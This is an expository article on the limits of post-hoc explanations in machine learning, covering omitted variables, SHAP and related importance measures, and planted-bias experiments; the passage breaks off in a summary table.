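In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues set out to show that explanations can get the sign of an effect wrong. The article is part of SHAP's documentation, and one of its five authors is Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP with Lee. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict who would renew. The model received eight features, including the customer's discount, monthly usage, the number of bugs the customer had reported and the company's advertising spending on that customer. The simulation also used how much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had run into, but the model did not receive these two variables.

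According to the SHAP plots, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. In the simulation's rule, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, running into one slightly lowers the chance, and a discount slightly raises it. Product need explains the difference. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs. They also report a larger share of those bugs, but they renew anyway. The simulated company also gives its biggest discounts to customers with little need for the product. In the code, one extra unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, directly adds about seven times as much to the renewal score as the largest possible discount.

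Dillon and colleagues point out that the model is good for forecasting revenue, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. The harm comes when someone uses the plots to make decisions and cuts the discounts.

In their story, the analysts notice the odd directions, check their code, and ask business colleagues, who explain them. So a post-hoc explanation can at least prompt someone to suspect a missing variable, as it did with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. But the person has to already know which direction to expect. SHAP also showed advertising spending raising the chance of renewal, which nobody would find odd, yet advertising has no effect in the simulation. The three features SHAP ranked as most important were discounts, advertising and bug reports, and all three were misleading guides to action.

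The advertising error differed in cause from the other two because all the variables behind it were recorded. Advertising rose with monthly usage and recent upgrades, both of which raise renewal, and the model used it as a proxy for them. Dillon and colleagues corrected this with double machine learning, which predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other recorded variables, subtracts those predictions, and looks for a relationship in what remains. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). Applied to discounts, the same method still produced a large negative estimate, because product need was not recorded and its influence could not be subtracted. Dillon and colleagues say the company would need some form of randomisation to measure the effect of discounts, such as giving them by lottery.

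A variable's score can also have an unexpected sign when nothing is missing from the data. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates patients who eat breakfast before a blood-glucose test. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading, and diabetes adds 40. Shapley values for predicting diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate make a large breakfast look protective. The calculation is correct, because a large breakfast can account for a high reading and so makes diabetes less likely. An analyst who took the unexpected sign as evidence of a missing variable would be looking for one that doesn't exist. The paper's corrected scores attribute nothing to carbohydrate, but computing them requires a diagram of what causes what, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the recorded ones.

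### Looking for the gap in accuracy and fidelity

The subscription example was made up as an illustration, so it can't show how often real explanations go wrong this way. In *Beyond development*, Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with real data from laboratory tests of 164 reinforced-concrete walls. The models predicted how far a wall can sway, which an established engineering formula relates to the wall's slenderness and the shear stress on it. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used these two features had an $R^2$, the share of variation explained, of 0.68 on walls held back for testing. With every recorded feature except shear stress, $R^2$ was 23.5% lower, or about 0.52. Keeping only the features with the highest importance scores in this second model raised $R^2$ by just 7.7%, to about 0.56. The researchers conclude that importance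 scores cannot account for the effect of an omitted variable.

The conclusion is right, but the two models differed in more than shear stress. The better model had two features and the worse one had ten, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from overfitting, and the test set had only about 50 walls. Comparing a model with all eleven features to the one with ten would have isolated the effect of shear stress. In any case, the researchers found the problem from the accuracy figures, and only because they had the missing variable and could put it back.

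Leaving out a variable might make explanations less faithful for some groups than for others, and an auditor could measure that difference without having the variable. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied this with LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained models with and without a variable that affects the outcome, and measured how often LIME's simple formula agreed with the model in each group. When the variable had a strong effect, leaving it out of a neural network widened the gap in agreement between the groups from 0.09 to 1.55 percentage points. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the gap stayed below 0.1 points with or without the variable.

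That is too weak a signal to rely on. In the same simulations, a gap of 27.6 points appeared when the relationship between a feature and the outcome differed between the groups and the network was not told which group a person was in. An auditor who found a gap would have no reason to blame a missing variable. On real income data for 48,842 people, leaving out nationality made the gap slightly smaller, not larger, for both types of model. (The paper's abstract calls the real-data findings on omitted variables consistent, which is hard to square with this result.)

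### Information the model had and ignored

An unused variable is easier to investigate because its values are on file, but you can't tell from its attribution whether ignoring it was a mistake. For example, debt might really affect repayment according to the curve from the previous section, $2t - t^2$. If applicants' debts are spread symmetrically around £10,000 and are unrelated to their other features, the best linear model gives debt a weight of zero. Every applicant then gets an attribution of zero for debt, as they would if debt had nothing to do with repayment.

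Low scores can mislead in practice too. When Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues reduced another type of model, a support vector machine, to its most important features, it performed worse. They suggest that the discarded features had mattered in combination with others.

The direct test is to train one model with the variable and another without it, then compare their errors on fresh cases. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the standard definition of this test, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

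$$\text{LOCO}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat m_{-j}(x_i^{-j}),\,y_i\big) - \ell\big(\hat m(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat m$ is the model trained on all the features, $\hat m_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the error on one case. The result would be zero for the bank's linear model, since removing a feature with no weight changes nothing. The bank would have to retrain with a method that can fit a curve, such as a decision tree. If the tree predicts repayment better with debt than without it, the linear model left out useful information.

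If the tree does no better, debt might be irrelevant, or other features might already contain the same information. A faster method, conditional feature importance, scrambles the feature and reuses the existing model, but it always gives zero to a feature that the model does not use, so retraining is necessary here. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) found that estimates from LOCO, which retrains the model, varied more than those from methods that reuse one model, and were often above or below zero for a feature that added nothing. A bank should therefore repeat the comparison over several training runs before interpreting a small difference.

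Even a perfect retraining experiment can overlook a variable that matters only in combination with a missing one. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, construct an example from four independent coin flips, $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $U$. When $U$ is 0, the outcome is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ. When $U$ is 1, the outcome is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_3$ differ. Without $U$, the best possible accuracy is 75%, and a model can reach it using $X_1$ with either $X_2$ or $X_3$. Dropping $X_2$ or $X_3$ alone therefore doesn't lower accuracy, and LOCO gives both a score of zero. If $U$ were recorded, accuracy would be 100%, and dropping $X_2$ would reduce it to 75%.

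### Credit for a variable outside the model

Observational SHAP can give a nonzero score to a variable that the model doesn't use, so it looks promising for finding omissions. In the simplest case, the model is $f = x_1$ and ignores a second variable, $x_2$. Both variables average zero, their correlation is 0.8, and the person whose prediction is being explained has a value of 1 for each. Interventional SHAP breaks the link between the two variables, so revealing $x_2$ never changes the expected output, and the scores are $(1, 0)$.

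Observational SHAP keeps the link. If $x_2$ comes first, knowing that it equals 1 raises the expected value of $x_1$, and therefore the expected output, from 0 to 0.8. Revealing $x_1$ afterwards adds the remaining 0.2. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds the full 1 and leaves nothing for $x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.2) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0) = 0.4$$

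Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the observational version is a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values someone types into the program. Only the typed values cause the output, and they can be changed without changing the person. They conclude that one should drop a feature by averaging over its typical values without regard to the person's other features, as interventional SHAP does. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, likewise calls the observational approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective".

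Observational scores can still help answer questions other than what the program computes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because observational scores spread credit across correlated genes, including some that affected the response but that the model had left out. For a biologist choosing which genes to test next, finding more of the relevant genes may be worth a few extra false leads.

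Chen and colleagues also suggest using these scores to detect bias, but this is less straightforward. In their mortality model, body mass index received credit even though it was not an input, and this reduced the other features' scores. If body mass index were a protected attribute, would this credit show that the model was using a proxy for it?

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines *proxy use* by two conditions: the proxy is associated with the protected attribute, and it has a causal influence on the output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) similarly warns that a feature could act as a proxy without the model using it, and recommends changing the feature to see whether the prediction changes. Waist circumference would meet both of the 2017 conditions in the mortality model, because it tends to rise with body mass index and the model gives it a weight.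 But the correlation and the weight are enough to establish that. The score for body mass index combines its correlations with all four inputs and doesn't identify which input carries the information. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

The score also can't show why the input is useful, which often decides whether its use is acceptable. The earlier model, $f = x_1$, could arise in two ways. If the true outcome is $y = x_1$, the model is using a real cause and $x_2$ has no effect. If the outcome is instead $y = 1.25x_2$, $x_1$ has no effect of its own, but the best model based on $x_1$ is $1.25 \times 0.8\,x_1 = x_1$, the same model. Its observational scores are $(0.6, 0.4)$ in both cases because they depend on the model and the correlation between the inputs, not on the outcomes. The 0.4 shows that the output correlates with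 $x_2$, but not whether the model uses $x_1$ as a proxy for $x_2$ or the two inputs are merely correlated.

A score of zero does not rule out a link between the model's inputs and the protected variable either. Let the protected variable be $x_2 = x_1^2$, with $x_1$ equally likely to be positive or negative. The model uses $x_1$, which determines $x_2$. But knowing $x_2$ does not indicate whether $x_1$ is positive or negative, so the expected output stays at zero and $x_2$ receives a score of zero.

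### Relative Feature Importance

To separate the two possibilities, someone has to bring in the outcomes and the values of the outside variable. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, propose a way to do this without retraining the model. Suppose an auditor obtains the savings of everyone in the bank's test data. The auditor estimates how incomes are distributed among people with a given level of savings, and replaces each person's income with a random draw from the distribution for their level. This preserves the link between income and savings and destroys whatever else income had to offer. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the altered records and measures how much its error grows:

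$$\text{RFI}_j^G = \mathcal{R}\big(Y, f(X_R, \tilde X_j^G)\big) - \mathcal{R}\big(Y, f(X_R, X_j)\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the average error, $X_j$ is the feature under study, $X_R$ is the model's other inputs, and $\tilde X_j^G$ is a random replacement for $X_j$ that preserves its relationship with the variables in the set $G$. The last step is to repeat the measurement with $G$ empty, which means shuffling the incomes at random. If income matters less when $G$ contains savings than when $G$ is empty, part of its importance came through its link with savings.

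The method gives different results for the two possibilities for $f = x_1$. Replacing $x_1$ in this way raises the average squared error by 0.72 when $y = x_1$, but doesn't change it when $y = 1.25x_2$, because $x_1$ then has no information about the outcome that isn't already in $x_2$.

König and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated records with three features and a common cause, $C$, which they kept out of training. $X_1$ affects the outcome and is independent of $C$. $X_2$ affects the outcome and also depends on $C$. $X_3$ has no effect on the outcome and is related to it only through $C$. The weights below come from their paper, and the importances, in units of squared error, are calculated from their set-up.

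| Feature | True weight | Weight in the model | Importance when shuffled | Importance relative to $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1.17 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0 |

The arithmetic is the same as in the savings example, but with more features. Because the model could not use $C$, it gave $X_3$ a weight it should not have had and inflated the weight on $X_2$. When importance was measured relative to $C$ and averaged over 30 runs, the importance of $X_1$ stayed the same, that of $X_2$ fell but remained above zero, and that of $X_3$ vanished.

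The method can also help identify proxies. In a second simulation, an undesirable variable influenced the outcome by two routes, one of which ran through a variable that an auditor might accept as a legitimate reason. The model gave practically no weight to either variable directly. König and colleagues could identify the feature that still carried the undesirable influence by first conditioning on the legitimate variable and then adding the undesirable one. In lending, for example, the undesirable variable might be race, the legitimate one income, and the feature postcode, which might still carry information about race after allowing for income.

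The method requires the auditor to already suspect which variable is missing and to have its values for the same people. The auditor must also draw realistic replacement values, which König and colleagues describe as an open research problem when there are many variables or continuous ones. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that implements the method, offers several ways to draw them. The most flexible uses a special kind of random forest and needs more computation. Replacements that ignore the model's other inputs can create unrealistic records, and the model may perform poorly on those for reasons unrelated to the missing variable. The significance tests treat the replacement procedure as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

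The method can also miss a variable that would improve the bank's predictions. If savings were unrelated to every recorded feature, conditioning on them would change no feature's importance, however strongly they predicted repayment. The method measures how much of a recorded feature's importance comes from its association with the missing variable, but the bank may care more about whether the missing variable would improve its predictions. It could find out by retraining the model with savings included. In the simulation above, adding $C$ would have cut the squared error from 0.40 to 0.25. Relative Feature Importance makes most sense for an outside auditor who can run the model but not rebuild it.

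### UNIVERSE

Even when nobody has the missing values, as is often the case, it may be possible to work out how much a feature's importance could change if somebody collected them. Economists do something similar for estimates of cause and effect. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) show how to bound omitted-variable bias by judging the most that the missing variables could explain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) explains in a case study from Booking.com that the bounds are informative only if the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden variables affect who receives the treatment.

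Donnelly and colleagues extend this idea to feature importance with a method called UNIVERSE. They argue that the economists' framework is too restrictive for measures such as SHAP. UNIVERSE starts from the Rashomon effect, the fact that quite different models can fit the same data equally well. For the concrete walls, for example, two random forests with almost identical accuracy shared only one of their four features, so SHAP credited different features in each.

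The quantity UNIVERSE tries to bound is a feature's importance to the ideal model, one that has both the recorded and the missing variables. In the bank's case, the procedure would go like this:

1. Imagine dividing applicants by savings. Within each savings level, the ideal model uses only recorded features, so it becomes an ordinary model of income, debt and so on. Nobody knows which model belongs to which level.
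2. Assume a limit, $\epsilon$, on how badly any of these models would do if the bank applied it to all its applicants. A low limit expresses a belief that the bank has already recorded most of what matters.
3. Find every model of a chosen type, such as small decision trees, whose error on the bank's data is below that limit plus a margin for sampling error and for the penalty on complicated trees. With high probability, this collection includes all the unknown models from step 1.
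4. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in the collection, and take the lowest and highest values.
5. Widen that range by a margin $\alpha$ for sampling error in the importances, and by a second assumed limit, $\tau$, on how much a model's reliance on the feature could differ between savings levels.

The result is an interval:

$$\Big[\min_f \Phi_j(f) - \tau - \alpha,\;\; \max_f \Phi_j(f) + \tau + \alpha\Big]$$

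$\Phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$, measured in the experiments as the rise in the model's error when the feature's values were replaced with those from other people's records.

To check the intervals on data with a known missing variable, Donnelly and colleagues took four real datasets, on reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine quality, and split each in half. They fitted a separate decision tree to each half, made sure that the two trees used different features, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. Then they merged the halves and hid which half each record came from. In 100 repetitions at each of six sample sizes, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the target of 80% on all four datasets. But in a related test with more than 10,000 records, intervals without the margin $\alpha$ never contained the importances for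 all the hidden models.

These results confirm the mathematics, but they make the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers supplied the correct values of $\epsilon$ and $\tau$. A bank would have to guess them. If it guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it guesses too high, the interval may be too wide to be useful. Sampling error widens the interval further. With a million candidate models and a 10% chance of missing one, the margin in step 3 is about 9 percentage points of error for 1,000 records and 3 points for 10,000.

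The other main difficulty is computation. Step 3 requires a list of every good model, and Donnelly and colleagues kept this manageable in their main experiments by using at most eight features and trees no more than three splits deep. Further experiments used an approximate list of random forests. UNIVERSE currently handles only classification, and they leave neural networks to future work.

They also applied it to a real credit dataset from FICO, the credit-scoring company. Its most powerful feature is a risk score that lenders buy from outside agencies, and every near-optimal model relies on that score. But the dataset does not include income. The best model had an error of 29%. When the researchers raised the limit $\epsilon$ to 32%, with $\tau$ at zero, the interval for the risk score reached zero, so its importance was no longer certain. With a larger $\tau$, the interval reached zero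 at a lower $\epsilon$.

An interval that includes zero means that, under the assumed limits, a missing variable might make the risk score unnecessary. It doesn't show that income is such a variable, or that one exists. Donnelly and colleagues therefore go further than the calculation supports when they conclude that other, more understandable features "could easily replace" the score. To test whether income could replace it, a lender would have to record applicants' incomes, retrain the model, and check whether it still needs the score.

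## Experiments that plant a bias and look for it in the explanations

In a planted-bias experiment, researchers train a model to rely on a signal they have chosen, then check whether explanations reveal it. This is a fairer test of explanations than looking for a missing variable, because the planted signal is in the input and changes the output, whereas few explanations can reveal a variable the model never received.

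Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who has to approve a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a tag the hospital adds to its images. They ask whether explanations would alert her to this.

### Building models with a known fault

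Adebayo and colleagues used three sets of images: hand X-rays that show a child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they altered the training images of a single class by adding a text tag, vertical stripes or a background blur. In one version of the hand X-rays, they put the tag "MGH" on the pre-puberty images, so a network could identify that class from the tag alone. The networks were a six-layer model and ResNet-50, both small by current standards.

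To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the altered class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many it now assigned to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

A score above 0.85 marked a model as biased. A score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals marked it as clean.

They then explained both kinds of model with four feature attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass). They also tested TCAV (a concept-based method) and influence functions (a form of training-data attribution).

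The researchers compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag. Each cell shows the range for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, with Guided Backpropagation in brackets.

| Measure | What it compares | Better if | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
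|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Biased model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | high | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Cause for concern | Biased and clean models' maps of an untagged image | low | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| False alarm | Biased and clean models' maps of a tagged image | low | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
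| False alarm against the tag | Clean model's map of a tagged image, and the tag alone | low | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |

### When the engineer suspects the signal

If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can select tagged images and ask for explanations of the class associated with the tag. The top row of the table shows that the biased models' maps then matched the tag moderately or well. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts to test.

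The blur was harder to detect. On the same measure, the maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three sets of images, and TCAV missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it specifically. A heat map can mark the background of a picture, but it can't show that the blur, rather than something else in the background, is what matters. LIME had the same limitation with the sepia photographs. Adebayo and colleagues note that a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues also found feature attributions ineffective for signals that people can't easily see.

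The blur result is less certain than it looks, though, because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays.

Influence functions gave a mixed result. When the researchers explained a biased model's prediction on an image that contained the signal, the most influential training images contained it more often. But so many of those images came from the correct class that the biased model scored higher than the clean one on a common measure of explanation quality, which made it look more trustworthy.

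### When nobody has named it

The second row of the table represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images. If a biased model's maps look just like a clean model's, the maps won't alert her to the bias. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test.

Their own numbers are less clear. On images without the tag, the similarity scores range from 0.32 to 0.42, excluding Guided Backpropagation, which is in or just above the band they call weak similarity. So the biased models' maps differed from the clean models' maps even on untagged images, and differed more there than on tagged images, where the scores were 0.45 to 0.68.

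This doesn't help the engineer, for two reasons. She has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and if she had a clean copy, she would use that instead. The difference might also have nothing to do with the tag, because two clean networks that start from different random weights can produce different maps. None of the four measures compares one clean network with another. If two clean networks also scored about 0.35, that score would not be a sign of bias.

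TCAV had a similar problem. When the researchers used only ordinary medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the biased and clean models. This evidence is limited, because the test could have missed a real difference and the hand X-rays had only six such concepts. The researchers also tried an automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

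### False alarms

A clean model should ignore the tag, so its map of a tagged image should not highlight the tag. The bottom row of the table shows that clean models' maps often did highlight it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag with a score of 0.76 for clean models and 0.71 for biased ones, so seeing the tag highlighted didn't help distinguish a biased model from a clean one. The maps were more useful on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.46 for clean models and 0.67 for biased ones.

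Some of these alarms may not be false. The spurious score counts only images whose predicted class switches to the altered class. A tag could still shift a clean model's output towards another class, or by too little to change the class, and a map that marked the tag would then be faithful to the model. The map would be wrong only if read as a claim that the tag decides the prediction. One can check by erasing the tag, running the model again and measuring how far the output moves.

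Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested explanation methods by adding a feature only after training. In their image test, they put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every test image of one class. The model could not have learned to associate the pixel with that class, yet several explanation methods marked it as important.

A network can react to a bright pixel that it never saw in training. One of the methods Tan and colleagues tested was occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. If the pixel had no effect, its occlusion score would be zero. They also proposed a correction that reduces the scores of features whose attributions are unstable under small changes, but it lowered their measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

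### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, because similarity scores can't show what a person would notice. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

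| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Biased model, not told | Clean model, told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had been warned and saw TCAV rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned.

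Among people who were not warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the biased model one point lower than the clean one, and one point lower than people who saw no explanation did. The paper marks both lower ratings as statistically significant. These explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but a median of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model. Influence functions lowered the clean model's rating just as much, so they made people warier without helping them tell the models apart.

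People who were warned but saw no explanations gave the biased model a 4 and the clean one a 3. The warning alone gave them no way to tell the models apart, so this reversal could easily be chance, which is a reason for caution about all these one-point differences.

### Could a machine read the maps better?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain evidence of bias that people can't see. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a biased or a clean model.

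For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 biased and 100 clean models, each from different starting weights. The signals were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The models identified simple shapes in two collections of artificial images, dSprites and 3dshapes. A classifier then learned to tell biased models from clean ones using the explanations from 70 of each. The researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using pictures that neither the models nor the classifier had trained on. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance.

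The idea comes from information theory. If biased and clean models are equally common, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{biased}}, P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $P_{\text{biased}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the classifiers rarely came close to the lowest possible loss, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

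With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes. With lists of influential training examples, it was 80% to 89% on dSprites and 68% to 87% on 3dshapes, and with concept-based explanations, 71% to 74% and 57% to 72%. Most surprisingly, the classifier still identified the biased models on 3dshapes at least 98% of the time from heat maps of pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it went with. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person to the bias.

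This partly fills the gap in the earlier experiment. The classifier succeeded on models it had never seen, so, at least for simple shapes, the maps from biased and clean models differed by more than random variation between training runs.

The classifier would not help the engineer much. It learned from 140 models that the researchers already knew to be biased or unbiased. All were trained for the same task, and the biased ones all used the same signal. To build 70 models with the right fault, the engineer would already need to know what the fault is. A better test of whether the classifier can detect unknown signals would be to train it on models that rely on squares and test it on models that rely on stripes.

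Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores. They compared heat maps of pure noise using the same method as Adebayo and colleagues, and the scores were all above 0.96. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images score below 0.00023. The index depends on how one scales the images, which probably explains the gap. Either way, a score such as 0.35 means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

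Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, were also more optimistic. They added three kinds of artificial signal to chest X-rays, so they knew what the explanations ought to show. They then tested five post-hoc methods along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and the researchers concluded that both could reliably identify faulty behaviour.

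### Biased predictions in hate-speech detection

Text is an easier case in one respect, because an attribution to a word is easy to read. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions can pick out individual predictions that depend on race, gender or religion. They did not plant a bias. They measured the bias that the models had already learned, by swapping the words that identify a group and running the model again:

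$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \Big|\,f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label, $g$ is the group that comment $x$ mentions, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment rewritten to mention group $g'$. They then calculated how closely the largest attribution on any identifying word tracked unfairness across comments.

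Some methods did well at detecting reliance on race in a dataset of online comments. For BERT, a small language model from 2018, the correlations were 0.66 for the absolute value of occlusion, 0.62 for attention (the weights the model uses to combine words) and 0.50 for the size of the gradient. They were only 0.21 for KernelSHAP and 0.06 for the average gradient with plus and minus signs kept. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, the best correlation was 0.32, and KernelSHAP's was 0.02. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, which is 44% for BERT's best method and 10% for Qwen's.

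Even so, when Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen's predictions with the largest gradients on race words, average unfairness was 5.02 in that half and 0.09 in the other. They also prompted Qwen to report whether bias had influenced its answers. Its output was "yes" for 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest.

It is hard to say how much of this success is specific to race. Gradients and the effect of swapping a word are both small when a model is very confident, so they could be correlated for any words. Repeating the calculation with words unrelated to race would show how much of the correlation comes from confidence. Occlusion has a different advantage, because removing a word and rerunning the model is nearly the same experiment as swapping the word.

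A person with a list of identifying words can swap them and measure unfairness directly, so they may not need the attribution. Wang and colleagues tried both approaches for choosing the fairest of several models, and direct measurement worked better. Among the newer language models, it ranked the candidates perfectly, and no attribution method consistently matched it. They suggest that training a model to be fairer also changes how its attributions behave, which makes attributions hard to compare between models.

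Attributions may be more useful when the list is incomplete. For gender, the researchers gave the attribution methods only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The correlations barely changed. Six people who knew they were looking for racial bias also read explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on it. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 for the best method and −0.08 for the worst.

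### Favourite words and positions

An attribution method can also be biased itself. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the models did no better than guessing. Over many strings, the highest-scoring item should therefore have appeared about equally often in each position.

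With plain gradients, the positions were not evenly spread. Kamp and colleagues measured how far they were from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For strings of commas and full stops, the distance was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where the gradients strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16 on the same strings. Some methods also favoured particular symbols. When each string contained the same set of punctuation marks in random order, plain gradients on ModernBERT scored 0.56 for uneven treatment of the marks, compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. Two standard tests of faithfulness did not detect either bias.

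The preference may come partly from the model. A network that has learned nothing useful can still react more strongly to the start of a text, and a gradient would correctly reflect that. Kamp and colleagues reply that different methods gave different patterns for the same network, so the model can't be the only source. They also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the least even spread.

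Explanations can wrongly suggest that a model has learned a shortcut. If a hate-speech classifier's explanations keep marking the first word, the model may have learned a shortcut from the data, or the explanation method may tend to mark first words regardless. To get a baseline, researchers could train the same kind of model on shuffled labels, explain it in the same way, and check how often the first word is still marked.

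### Newer planted-bias tests

Several recent methods come with their own planted-bias tests. *Learn to Rank*, a 2026 paper on heat maps, added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and briefly retrained a vision transformer, a newer type of image model than ResNet-50. The retrained model recognised 100% of the sunglasses images that contained the circle. The method produces its heat maps with a second network, which had learned in advance from the original model. This network's first map marked ordinary features of the sunglasses and missed the circle. The map moved towards the circle as the network was adjusted to the retrained model over up to five rounds. An explanation tool built for one version of a model can therefore miss a shortcut that a later version has learned.

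*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a patch on a growing share of the training images, then added the same patch to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the model increasingly mistook these ships for dogs, and more of the most strongly marked pixels fell inside the patch. This is useful because the explanation showed the fault more strongly as the fault grew. *GridVQA-X* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that answer questions about pictures. It generates tasks that isolate two shortcuts, answering from a keyword in the question and answering from the background.

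In both heat-map tests, the researchers knew what the signal was, could see it, and examined images that contained it. The older methods also did well under these conditions.

### Why the results differ

Three conditions account for much of the disagreement: whether anyone had named the signal, whether a person could see it, and whether the inputs being explained contained it.

| Experiment | Named in advance? | Visible? | In the explained inputs? | Result |
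|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies (2016) | No, but nearly half the students guessed it | Yes | Yes | Nearly all the students mentioned snow |
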